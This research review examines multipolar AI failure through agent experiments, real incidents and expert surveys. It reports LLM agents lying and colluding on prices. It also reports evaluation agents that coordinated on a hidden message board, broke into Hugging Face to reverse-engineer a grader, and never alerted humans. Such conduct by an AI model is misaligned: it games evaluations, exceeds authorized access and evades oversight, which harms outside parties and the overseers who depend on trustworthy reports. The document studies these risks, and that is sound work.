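In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences with sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, 20 simulated people chose between them, and El and Zou trained the model on the winner.

Their most striking figure is a 189 percent increase in disinformation on social media, from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's posts. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was Llama's disinformation, which fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent even as its posts became more popular.

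It is less clear that audiences rewarded the harm itself. One training method raised the share of misleading sales pitches by Qwen from 0.9 to 1.4 percent but barely changed its sales. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen versions would separate the harm caused by the audience's choices from the harm caused by the training process. Training did make at least Llama more persuasive, since human shoppers preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

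Other experiments had mixed results on whether agents profit from bad behavior. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a study in which agents bidding for contracts rewrote their own instructions, learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more work. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten models chose content for a simulated market. They chose harmful content 14.8 percentage points more often on average when the task was presented as a matter of economic survival, and the rate rose for every model. But they did so from the start rather than learning to, and the agents that behaved ethically earned more. If owners had kept only the most profitable agents, competition in this market would have improved behavior.

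*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tests selection across a population by letting agents imitate the most successful strategies. Large groups tended to end up with poor results for everyone, as a shared fishery would if each owner copied whoever caught the most fish. This experiment supports the selection claim more directly than training one model to please an audience does.

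Rivals can also behave badly without any selection. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails that 13 models sent while running competing vending-machine businesses. Each of the 20 simulations covered one year and usually four businesses. Nobody told the agents to deceive or collude. The researchers classed 12.6 percent of the emails as misaligned, using a language model as judge and software that compared claims with the simulation's records. About two-thirds of these emails contained false statements, and about a fifth proposed or hinted at collusion. The agents' recorded reasoning confirmed bad intent in only 33 of 218 flagged cases, so some of the false statements may have been mistakes.

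An agent's odds of sending a misaligned email were 65 percent higher if the recipient had recently sent one to that agent. This could start a cycle of bad behavior, but the odds also fell by about 10 percent every 30 days, which would reduce them to about a quarter of their original level over the year. The decline appeared within individual agents, so it did not come only from dishonest businesses going bankrupt. More capable models behaved neither better nor worse. Li and colleagues compared the models' profits with and without rivals but did not compare the models' honesty, so the study does not show that competition caused the misconduct.

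### High prices without an agreement

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) traces research on collusion between pricing programs to Emilio Calvano and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that simple programs could learn by trial and error to keep prices high. In 2024, Sara Fish and colleagues found similar behavior in GPT-4 agents, which they had asked to maximize long-run profit without mentioning cooperation.

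In both experiments, every seller in a market used the same kind of program. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) instead mixed models from four companies. Four sellers, each paying 1.00 to supply one unit, set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. They would all charge 1.33 if each pursued only its own immediate interest, and 2.05 if they acted as a single monopoly. At the monopoly price, each earns 0.20 per round. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 would earn 0.34 and leave each rival with 0.08, so each has a strong incentive to undercut the others.

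Lee used the companies' cheapest models, with as little reasoning as each allowed, and ran each of 11 combinations 20 times. The table shows the average price in seven of these combinations and the share of the possible gain from collusion that the sellers captured.

| Sellers | Average price | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
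| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT sellers earned less than they would have under ordinary competition because their prices drifted so high that customers left. Where collusion succeeded, each system served its owner at the customers' expense, which supports Critch's argument that loyal systems can still do harm.

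The same results count against the claim that outcomes do not depend on which agents take part. Replacing two of the four Claude sellers with DeepSeek reduced the captured gain from 79 to 33 percent. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, and markets that included Gemini tended to settle at higher prices than the same partners reached without it. Gemini earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers in the same market because they charged slightly less and took its customers.

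*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that collusion is harder to sustain when some sellers are less patient than others, because impatient sellers care more about the immediate profit from undercutting. By contrast, *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) shows that automatically improving the sellers' instructions can make collusion more stable, and that the resulting strategies also work in unfamiliar markets.

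### Swapping the agents

The most direct way to test agent-agnosticism is to replace an agent while a process is running. Cahyono (2026) did this in *Sticky Collusion* and found no earlier study that had replaced a colluding language model.

In Cahyono's experiment, two agents check each other's work on computer code. A rule forbids them to approve anything without reading the partner's complete log. The logs are at least 2,000 characters long, but a message can hold only 200. The agents earn points for correct verdicts, so they usually do best by breaking the rule and trusting a summary. Cahyono counts it as collusion when both do this. Once collusion had formed, Cahyono saved 15 histories for each of three models, then resumed them with one condition changed.

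When a fresh copy of the same model replaced one agent and the rewards continued, collusion returned within five rounds in 43 of 60 runs. When the newcomer was a different model, it returned in 69 of 90. If the rewards stopped, the newcomer always followed the rule and the pair never colluded, although the remaining agent kept approving unverified work. Letting the agents send complete logs ended the problem immediately. They then accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of work that Cahyono had deliberately made faulty.

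This resembles a very small RAAP. Collusion could return after an agent was replaced because the reward drew the newcomer in, and changing the conditions was a better way to end it than replacing an agent. But the outcome also depended on the models. Collusion returned in 56 of 60 runs that paired DeepSeek with another model, but in only 13 of 30 that paired GPT with Gemini. Stopping the rewards had little effect on most pairs that kept their memories, whereas erasing both agents' memories at once ended collusion in every history.

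The two agents also had identical jobs. Critch's claim covers agents with different jobs, since the production web ends the same way whether companies automate their managers or their engineers first. Researchers could test this by having two models swap jobs as manager and programmer, or as bank and manufacturer, and checking whether the group's behavior changed, but none of these experiments did so.

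*Artificial Institutions* (2026) provides indirect evidence on whether group outcomes are agent-agnostic. It kept the agents and payoffs fixed while changing the rules of trade, for instance from posted prices to bargaining in pairs. This altered the results about as much as switching between very different families of models did. If the process were agent-agnostic, the rules would matter far more than the model. A single participant can even rescue a group. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), competing firms undercut one another until the market collapsed, but a firm run by a small model trained to stabilize the market also benefited its untrained competitors.

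### What the laboratory leaves out

Results from one model may not hold for another. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports markedly different patterns of cooperation across model families, and *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) concludes that a result from one model is not evidence about language models in general. Small details of the set-up, such as the format in which a prompt describes an agent's personality, may also affect results. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) recommends that researchers test for such effects before they draw conclusions.

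The experiments are also short. Cahyono followed most pairs for five rounds after a change, and Lee's markets lasted 200 rounds, while the slower versions of the production web take years. Longer studies would be hard to run, because running 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* once with every kind of team already takes about 370 hours.

Researchers choose the incentives too. The sepsis budget made it impossible to satisfy both goals, and the agents in *Sticky Collusion* could not approve any work without breaking the rule. Such designs make conflicts easy to study, but they can't show how often similar conflicts arise in ordinary work. The stakes were simulated, and the agents had no way to lobby a government or buy the land that people need for food, so the experiments did not test whether people could stop a harmful process. In the sepsis task, nobody outside the team checked the program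 before the final test. A hospital that first tried it on past patients could have found the missed cases, which the agents had not looked for.

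## What deployed systems and real incidents show

On 6 May 2010, trading programs owned by many competing firms helped to erase about $1 trillion in share value within minutes on the American stock market, which, unlike laboratory markets, has savers, courts and regulators. Most of these programs followed fixed rules and were far simpler than today's AI agents. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, investigated the crash. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), traces it to one very large sale in an already unsettled market.

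### The flash crash

Prices had been falling all day on bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth over $4 billion. E-minis are futures contracts on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The official report did not name the seller, but officials confirmed to the Los Angeles Times (2010) that it was the asset manager Waddell & Reed.

The firm's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. This activity made the firm's program sell faster. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000 because the same contracts keep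 changing hands, such a program sells 2,700 a minute instead of 900, although no new buyer has arrived. The firm's program finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size by the same firm had taken over five hours.

Shares fell by 5 to 6 percent between 2:41 and 2:45:28, when an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The contract then began to recover and was back at its earlier price by 2:55. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) describes stranger moves in some individual shares, including Accenture, which fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and was back at $39.51 a minute later, and Apple, which briefly traded for almost $100,000 a share. Most prices were normal again by 3:00. Exchanges later canceled over 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60 percent away from those moments earlier.

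Regulators then added more automatic pauses. According to the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*, a trial of pauses for single shares began in June 2010, and in May 2012 the agency approved limits that prevent trades far from a share's recent price. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* reports that the agency also lowered the first threshold for stopping the whole market from a 10 percent fall, which the crash did not reach, to 7 percent, which it would have passed.

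It is less certain that a pause ended the crash. Aldrich and his co-authors found that reports of trades in a large index fund arrived later and later as prices fell. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labeled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterward. Traders may have come back because they could again tell which prices were current. Aldrich and his co-authors call this finding preliminary, but if it is right, reliable data might prevent a crash like this one, while a pause can only interrupt it after it has started.

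### Was anyone responsible?

CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said of the 2010 flash crash, "There was no one culprit" (Chilton 2010, in *Crash Cart*). Critch and Russell take the same view in TASRA, citing the crash as an example of diffusion of responsibility. Other accounts blame one of two traders.

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, defended Waddell & Reed's selling during the May 2010 flash crash. It said the firm was legitimately protecting a $75 billion portfolio and that its contracts made up less than 9 percent of trading while it was selling. The program was designed to stay near 9 percent however much it sold, so this percentage does not show that the sale was harmless. The firm said it had not meant to disrupt the market and was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

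The other candidate is Navinder Sarao, a trader working alone in London. He placed large sell orders, which he intended to cancel, to make other traders expect prices to fall. On the day of the crash these orders came to about $200 million, more than a fifth of all orders in the period, according to Fortune (2016). In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders. The CFTC (2016) announced that he had also admitted manipulating the market on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010, and that it was seeking over $38 million from him.

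Sarao admitted to manipulation on the day of the crash, but that does not show he caused it. Aldrich and colleagues examined the exchange's records of every E-mini order, timed to the thousandth of a second. They found that orders priced too far from the market to be filled, as Sarao's were, had little or no effect on later prices. They concluded that he was highly unlikely to have caused the crash and could not have foreseen it. They could not rule out that some trading programs reacted to his orders and frightened other traders away, because nobody outside the firms knows how those programs worked. Sarao's share of the blame was still in dispute when a judge sentenced him in 2020, according to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*.

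The crash was largely structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. It would probably still have happened without Sarao. If Waddell & Reed had spread its sale over five hours, as it had before, the crash probably would not have happened that afternoon, but another large seller could have set off a similar one. In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the chance of a new crash depends on the ratio of high-frequency traders to investors who trade on what companies are worth, not on which particular firms are trading. The crash therefore fits the definition of multipolar failure in everything except its size, because neither Sarao's crime nor Waddell & Reed's careless selling was primarily responsible for the trillion-dollar fall.

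### Gas stations that stopped undercutting each other

Pricing software can cause harm that is less dramatic but lasts much longer. German gas stations have had to report every price change to a government database since 2013. The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020). Stations do not announce when they start using pricing software, so the economists looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often, in different amounts, and faster after a rival's change. Many did so from 2017, when the software was widely available.

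A station might buy the software because it expects a profitable year, which would make the software look more effective than it is. The economists therefore used the decisions of each station's brand. If a head office promotes the software to all its stations, each one becomes more likely to adopt it for reasons unrelated to local conditions.

Adopting the software raised profit margins by about 9 percent on average, but not at stations without a local competitor. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted it and rose by 28 percent if both did, or about 2 cents on a margin of 8 cents a liter. If the gains had come only from better predictions of demand, stations without competitors should have gained too. The increase took about a year to appear, which is consistent with the programs gradually learning not to undercut each other, as programs did in the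 laboratory studies.

The economists could not see the software's code, so they could not show that it had learned to collude. Prices can also rise simply because some sellers can change them faster than others. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay studied five online sellers of allergy medicine, some of which could change prices hourly and others only daily or weekly. A slow seller knows that a fast rival will respond to any price cut almost immediately, so it has little reason to cut. Everyone's prices can then stay high without an agreement or any learning.

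Under either explanation, the German software served its owners at the customers' expense, as the colluding sellers did in Lee's simulated markets. But 2 cents a liter is far less harm than in the production web scenario.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The largest documented incident among AI agents took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately, but some found a way to leave one another messages. Together they broke into Hugging Face, an outside company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data.

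OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorized message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents sent over 70,000 messages and files.

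Most of these agents had exercises that could not be solved in the permitted way. They soon worked out the correct answers, but believed that a grader would read their records and reject any answer obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. An automated analysis found signs of this motive in 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. OpenAI's grader did not read the records, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score."

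Many agents recognized that the attack went beyond their instructions, and a few held back. One refused to take part. Another wanted to email a real person for access to some data, asked for permission on the message board, and dropped the idea when one of the others objected. Only three to six agents considered telling a human about the attack, and none did.

The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, about 1,300 very long agent transcripts, and a copy of the message board. They think their data cover over 90 percent of what the agents did there. They had to rely on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material. The investigators caught these AI readers making mistakes and could not rule out that they had lied. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents under investigation had falsified, apparently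 as small tests. The number of participants is therefore more reliable than any statement about their motives. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

### One misaligned model or a group effect?

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests a simple explanation: OpenAI trained a model that cheats when it is stuck and then ran many copies of it. Agents usually started looking for ways to cheat before they found the message board. Their readiness to help one another may also have come from training, since an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in some situations.

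The simple explanation does not account for what the agents achieved together. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercises, because the results might help others. An isolated agent would have no reason to do this. One agent took over the notes of another whose time was running out, then sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The attack also spread by example. The share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent after one of them showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Chassang, whose farming model is about agents that multiply, thinks that ideas multiplied here instead. Each visible success helped the agents behind it persuade others.

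The message board also behaved somewhat like a RAAP. Agents left one another messages in June, and OpenAI erased them on 6 July while fixing a security problem. Within two days, newly launched agents had set up two more boards, apparently without knowing about the old one. Replacing the agents and erasing their messages did not stop the behavior from returning, because the new agents faced the same impossible exercises and could still reach a shared system. MINT Research's summary of OpenAI's account supports this explanation. Of the 898 exercises, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. Removing these exercises might have done more good than removing any particular agent.

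The model's own misalignment probably gave the agents their aim, and interaction made them far more capable of pursuing it. A direct test would give the same exercises to agents that really were isolated, and then to a mixed group from several developers. The investigators could not run this test because they had no access to the research model.

The incident supports Hammond and colleagues' advice to test agents together as well as in isolation, but it does not settle the dispute between Critch and Christiano. The agents were disobeying their principal, so this was not a case of well-aligned systems failing together. It was not a multipolar failure either, because one company built and launched the agents and set their exercises.

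### Slow indicators of human influence

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, gradual disempowerment should appear as a trend in how much people defer to AI and how much the economy needs people, rather than as an incident.

Two of those authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote *Who's in Charge?*, which looked for signs of disempowerment in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers used an AI system to judge whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but these were more common when the subject was something like relationships. Users tended to rate the worrying conversations more highly than others. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, worrying ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

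The gradual accounts predict that increase, but people may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems with a chatbot, or different people may have started using it. The researchers judged only the potential for harm, because they could seldom see what users did next. Following the same people over time would be more informative. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) suggests what to look for, using a mathematical model in which each round of advice converts a fraction of a person's remaining independence into reliance, while a fraction of existing reliance fades. If those fractions are 10 and 5 percent, someone who starts by following no advice follows about half of it after nine rounds and levels off at two-thirds. A flat trend could therefore mean that people are keeping their independence or that they have already lost most of what they will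 lose. Taking the assistant away for a while would help distinguish these cases if, as Oberman assumes, reliance fades with disuse.

The labor share is the part of a country's income that goes to workers. If AI were replacing workers, the labor share should fall faster as AI spreads, and fall most in the industries that use AI most. In December 2026 the International Business Times reported that pay and benefits had been 49.6 percent of American gross domestic income in the third quarter. This can't be compared directly with the 60 percent that Kulveit and colleagues give as the long-run figure, because theirs is a share of national income, which leaves out the cost of replacing worn-out buildings and equipment. If that cost is about a sixth of gross income, 49.6 percent of gross income is about 59.5 percent of net income, close to their figure.

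The gross share has nevertheless fallen a long way from around 58 percent in 1970. Most of the decline came before modern AI, and economists have blamed weaker unions, foreign competition and the growth of a few very profitable companies. The AI boom could also reduce the gross share even if AI replaced no workers. Computer chips go out of date quickly, so a country that fills data centers with them spends more of its income on new chips.

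Unemployment is a more direct measure of whether the economy still needs people. HRD America reported a historically low American rate of 4.0 percent for November 2026. Under the gradual accounts, people should eventually find it harder to get work even while the economy grows, and the jobs should not come back in the next boom. An ordinary recession would also raise unemployment, but output would fall and the job losses would be temporary. The unemployment rate can miss people who have given up looking for work, so the share of working-age adults with jobs is a better measure. Today's low rate is evidence against the claim that AI has already made workers unnecessary, but it is weak evidence about the next decade, because building data centers and adapting businesses to AI create jobs that may not last.

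### Who could stop it, and how quickly

So far, people have been able to reverse the sudden failures. In 2010, one exchange could pause trading and others could cancel the worst trades. In 2026, Hugging Face could lock the agents out. The exchanges and Hugging Face didn't need permission from the programs' owners.

The slower changes have no such switch. A German gas station that gave up its software would lose money, and using the software is legal. A government could limit how often stations may raise their prices, as Austria did, but someone would first have to notice the problem and pass a rule. Reversing a fall in labor's share of income would take new taxes or labor laws, and years of argument. These few cases suggest that harm is harder to undo when it is gradual and involves many owners, as in the situation Critch and Kulveit both describe.

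Past incidents can't show whether an irreversible one is possible. Researchers can study a failure only if it leaves them and their institutions able to, so the record would contain only reversible failures even if irreversible ones were possible. They can still learn from it how much each recovery depended on luck. In the attack on Hugging Face, most of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July, a day before the company locked out the rest. The investigators think some outside process shut them down, and according to MINT Research, this was not because anyone had detected the attack.

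## What researchers say when asked: surveys and personal estimates

Past incidents can't show how likely an irreversible failure is, so researchers have asked one another. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) surveyed specialists on which kinds of AI catastrophe they found most likely. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 people, most of them at organizations that work on AI safety or governance, including CHAI, and 75 (56 percent) replied. The options did not include Critch's production web because he published it seven months later.

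Respondents to the survey had to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or something else, was the cause. They did not estimate how likely such a catastrophe was. A researcher who thinks a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of happening, and who gives one scenario 12 percent, believes there is a 1.2 percent chance of a catastrophe caused by that scenario. Two of the scenarios came from Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like*.

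| Option | What happens | Is it multipolar failure? |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world | No, this is the unipolar case |
| *What Failure Looks Like*, part 2 | Several AI systems, trained by accident to seek influence, turn on people once they are capable enough | Partly: there are many systems, but each is misaligned |
| *What Failure Looks Like*, part 1 | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence | This is the closest match |
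| War | AI makes a war between people catastrophic | Sometimes, as in the flash war |
| Misuse | One or more actors deliberately use AI to do harm | Rarely, because somebody is to blame |
| Other | Anything else | It depends on the respondent |

The median estimates for the five named scenarios were all between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other" was 20 percent. Most researchers had clear favorites, but the medians were similar because they disagreed about which scenarios were likely. Sixty-four percent gave three or more of the scenarios a chance of 10 percent or less, and at least one researcher gave each scenario a chance of 70 percent or more. The researchers were also unsure of their estimates, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0, for answers picked at random, to 6, for the certainty one has about a fair die.

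The median respondent gave a total of 50 percent to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI systems take control. That left substantial probability for other dangers, but it does not show how many researchers shared Critch's view that multipolar dangers matter most. Two people who expected the same events could have given different answers. Christiano would probably have put the production web under part 1 of his own essay, because he thinks its companies' systems are misaligned, while Critch could have put it under "other", because he thinks the systems are loyal. The 20 percent for "other" also does not measure belief in multipolar failure, since at least a few of the respondents who explained that answer described variations on the takeover scenarios.

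The war option was also unclear. A reader commenting on the survey asked about a nuclear war in 2050 that well-aligned AI would have prevented had it been built in time. Clarke and colleagues had meant to count such cases, but one respondent remembered being unsure whether to include them. The researchers acknowledge that the scenarios overlapped and advise readers to treat the results cautiously.

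### Who answers

People usually choose to work full-time on AI risk because they think the risk is serious. Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* compares the survey with one from 2012 to 2014, in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom approached 550 people with some claim to expertise. Respondents in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20 percent, and technical researchers put it at around 7 percent. Alexander adds that people who find the subject silly may not respond.

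Larger surveys rely less on a small circle of respondents, but their questions are broader. In a survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction from human-level AI at about 5 to 10 percent. AI Impacts lists destructive competition among the possible causes, but treats the survey as general evidence that doesn't support any particular scenario.

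Specialists still disagreed in 2025 about whether AI will escape human control within several years. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's summary of expert opinion, in which some experts consider this implausible, some consider it likely, and others give it a modest chance but think it deserves attention because it would be so severe. The definition of losing control covers any situation with no clear way to regain it, so it doesn't distinguish a sudden takeover from a gradual loss.

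### The 2025 survey of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts about multi-agent risk by name. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 and covered 24 risks from the AI Risk Repository. Experts estimated how much harm each risk they knew about would do by 2030.

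Four of the 24 bear on multipolar failure:

- **Multi-agent risks** come from the incentives of interacting AI systems, which can lead to conflict or collusion, or from the structure that connects them, which can lead to cascading failures and selection pressures. Of the 272 experts, 109 claimed expertise here.
- **Competitive dynamics** means a race between AI developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems (68 experts).
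- **Loss of human agency and autonomy** happens when people delegate key decisions to AI, or AI makes decisions that reduce their control (127 experts).
- **Power centralization** means that AI concentrates power and resources in the hands of a few (80 experts).

If companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and power centralization an 18 percent chance. If both made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the estimates fell to 7 percent for competitive dynamics and 11 percent for power centralization. No risk on the list, including multi-agent risks, fell below 5 percent.

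The experts had been told to assume that organizations and governments would make the effort to restrain a race, so the large fall for competitive dynamics doesn't necessarily mean they thought restraint would be fairly easy in practice. In Critch's stories, competition prevents that effort. The 7 percent therefore leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is getting organizations and governments to make the effort at all.

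"Catastrophe" here is far milder than extinction. More than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy would each count. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. A reader of the forum post *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered harm from every source instead of just AI. If not, experts may have been estimating how dangerous cyberattacks or inequality are in general, rather than how much danger AI adds.

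The study is a poor test of gradual disempowerment. Its definition of lost agency includes people who merely feel disempowered or whose minds weaken from disuse, and five years is short for a process that Duvenaud expects to begin with a long comfortable period. Saeri and colleagues also suspect that their severity scale made security disasters easier to imagine than slow social change.

In their written comments, experts described multi-agent risk in different ways. One expected people to lose track of millions of autonomous agents and become too dependent on them to switch them off, a scenario similar to the production web. Another called multi-agent systems a catalyst for other dangers rather than a separate danger, and someone with that view might reasonably record the harm under cyberattacks. The experts also disagreed about whether companies that supply computing and data should be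 responsible for what interacting agents do. Saeri and colleagues consider this a dispute about values, which more data would not settle.

The ranking depended on the question and on who answered it. Competitive dynamics tied for the most severe risk among people who claimed to know about it. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, it did not make the top five: weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, disinformation, the loss of a shared reality, and dangerous capabilities. Specialists may rate a risk as more severe because they understand it better than their colleagues do, or they may have specialized in it because it already worried them.

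Recruitment could have had a similar effect. The researchers invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them, or 20 percent, took part. The other participants came through a public sign-up form and professional networks. About 79 percent were from Europe or North America. In other studies, experts in a subject have often given higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting.

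### Critch's figures

Surveys average the views of people who may be imagining different scenarios, a problem that one person's estimates can at least avoid. In 2021, while arguing with Carl Shulman about whether great powers would restrain their companies, Critch put the chance of a race to the bottom this century at at least 10 percent. In this scenario, two or more cultures each keep reducing their control over AI, and the safety of what it does, until humanity dies out against its will. He put the chance of one AI system or group taking over the world at about 3 percent at most.

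He explained both numbers as prices in a prediction market. He would bid 10 cents for a contract that paid $1 if the race to the bottom happened, and he would sell the same kind of contract on a unipolar takeover for 3 cents. This made 10 percent his minimum estimate for the race to the bottom and 3 percent his maximum for a takeover. He said both estimates had fallen a good deal over the previous three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss what could go wrong and governments were pressing to regulate technology companies.

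His later numbers are much higher. In October 2024, Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2050 at about 85 percent. He divided this into two parts:

- **Loss of control (35 percent):** People lose control of one of the first few artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems. He thought the decisive events would most likely happen by 2030, with everyone dead before 2040.
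- **Gradual surrender (50 percent):** People keep control at first, then slowly give up the Earth to AGI. He thought this would most likely become inevitable between 2030 and 2040, and the last people would die in the decade after that.

The 50 percent covers only worlds that avoid the early loss of control, which make up 65 percent of the total. Critch's estimates therefore imply that if humanity avoided that loss of control, its chance of dying from the second danger would be 50/65, or about 77 percent.

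Both estimates rose after 2021, but the one for losing control of an early system rose by a larger factor. He is best known for warning about multipolar failure, and in 2021 he thought it at least three times as likely as a unipolar takeover. By 2024 he thought gradual surrender only about 1.4 times as likely as an early loss of control, and considered the latter, more familiar danger almost as serious. The comparison is rough, since an early AI system could escape without taking over the world, and the 2021 figures covered the whole century.

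Critch bases these numbers on his judgment, not a model, and says that judgment comes from years of research and over a decade of private forecasting. His forecast for AGI is easier to check than a forecast of human extinction, which nobody could score if it came true. He gave AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2025 and an 80 percent chance of arriving before the end of 2029.

### Industrial dehumanization

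Critch calls the gradual route "industrial dehumanization", in which industries automate until the economy no longer needs people as workers or customers. This is the production web scenario with a new explanation of why nobody stops it.

In 2021 Critch's explanation was competition between companies whose owners would all have preferred to slow down. In 2024 he added "successionism", the acceptance that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes. He expects 1 to 10 percent of people to tolerate the change and to grow more powerful as it proceeds, until they die too. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he thinks more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, would accept human extinction for the sake of some other goal.

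The AI systems can be perfectly obedient throughout, as in his 2021 story about a subculture that cared more about business than about human survival. But in the new version it is less clear that nobody is to blame, since some of the people involved know where it is leading and help it along. The estimate of successionism is the easiest of his figures to improve. An anonymous survey could ask a random sample of developers whether humanity deserves to be replaced, and whether those who say yes would still say so if that included their own children.

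Critch proposes that humanity act like an industry lobby. Companies in health care, agriculture, education and entertainment make money by meeting people's needs, so they have a commercial reason to support policies that keep people alive and well. He wants these industries to gain enough from AI over the next few years to keep pace with those that serve machines. He also thinks products change minds faster than arguments do, and says ChatGPT did more to alert governments to AI than all earlier reports combined.

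Critch worked first on theorems about programs that read each other's code, then on video games designed to include caring relationships, and now on health care. Patients hire his company to collect their medical records, research a question about their health and prepare them for a doctor's appointment. He still spends at least a day each week on controlling AI, but he thinks many other people now work on that, and few are preparing for what happens to human industries afterward. He would also consider helping patients worthwhile even if humanity did not survive.

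Readers of Critch's post doubted the plan. One asked how people could keep rules in their favor without economic, political or military power. Critch agreed that they couldn't, and said they must therefore keep some power, for example as health care customers. Customers have that power only while they can pay, which would be hard if automation ended most wages. Another reader pointed out that almost everyone with power today would strongly oppose human extinction. On this view, the problem is that people don't agree enough about where events are heading, and AI that helped them reason and forecast might do more good than a health company.

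The reader who asked about power also thought that any technology able to kill everyone within ten years would do so before industries had time to displace people. Critch agreed about the next ten years, but his 50 percent estimate is mostly about deaths in the 2040s.

### How the categories change the numbers

Critch's 35 percent for loss of control includes cases where an AI system escapes and then builds the factories that ruin the Earth. If he had first asked whether automated industry killed everyone, the same beliefs would have given a higher estimate for industrial dehumanization and a lower one for loss of control.

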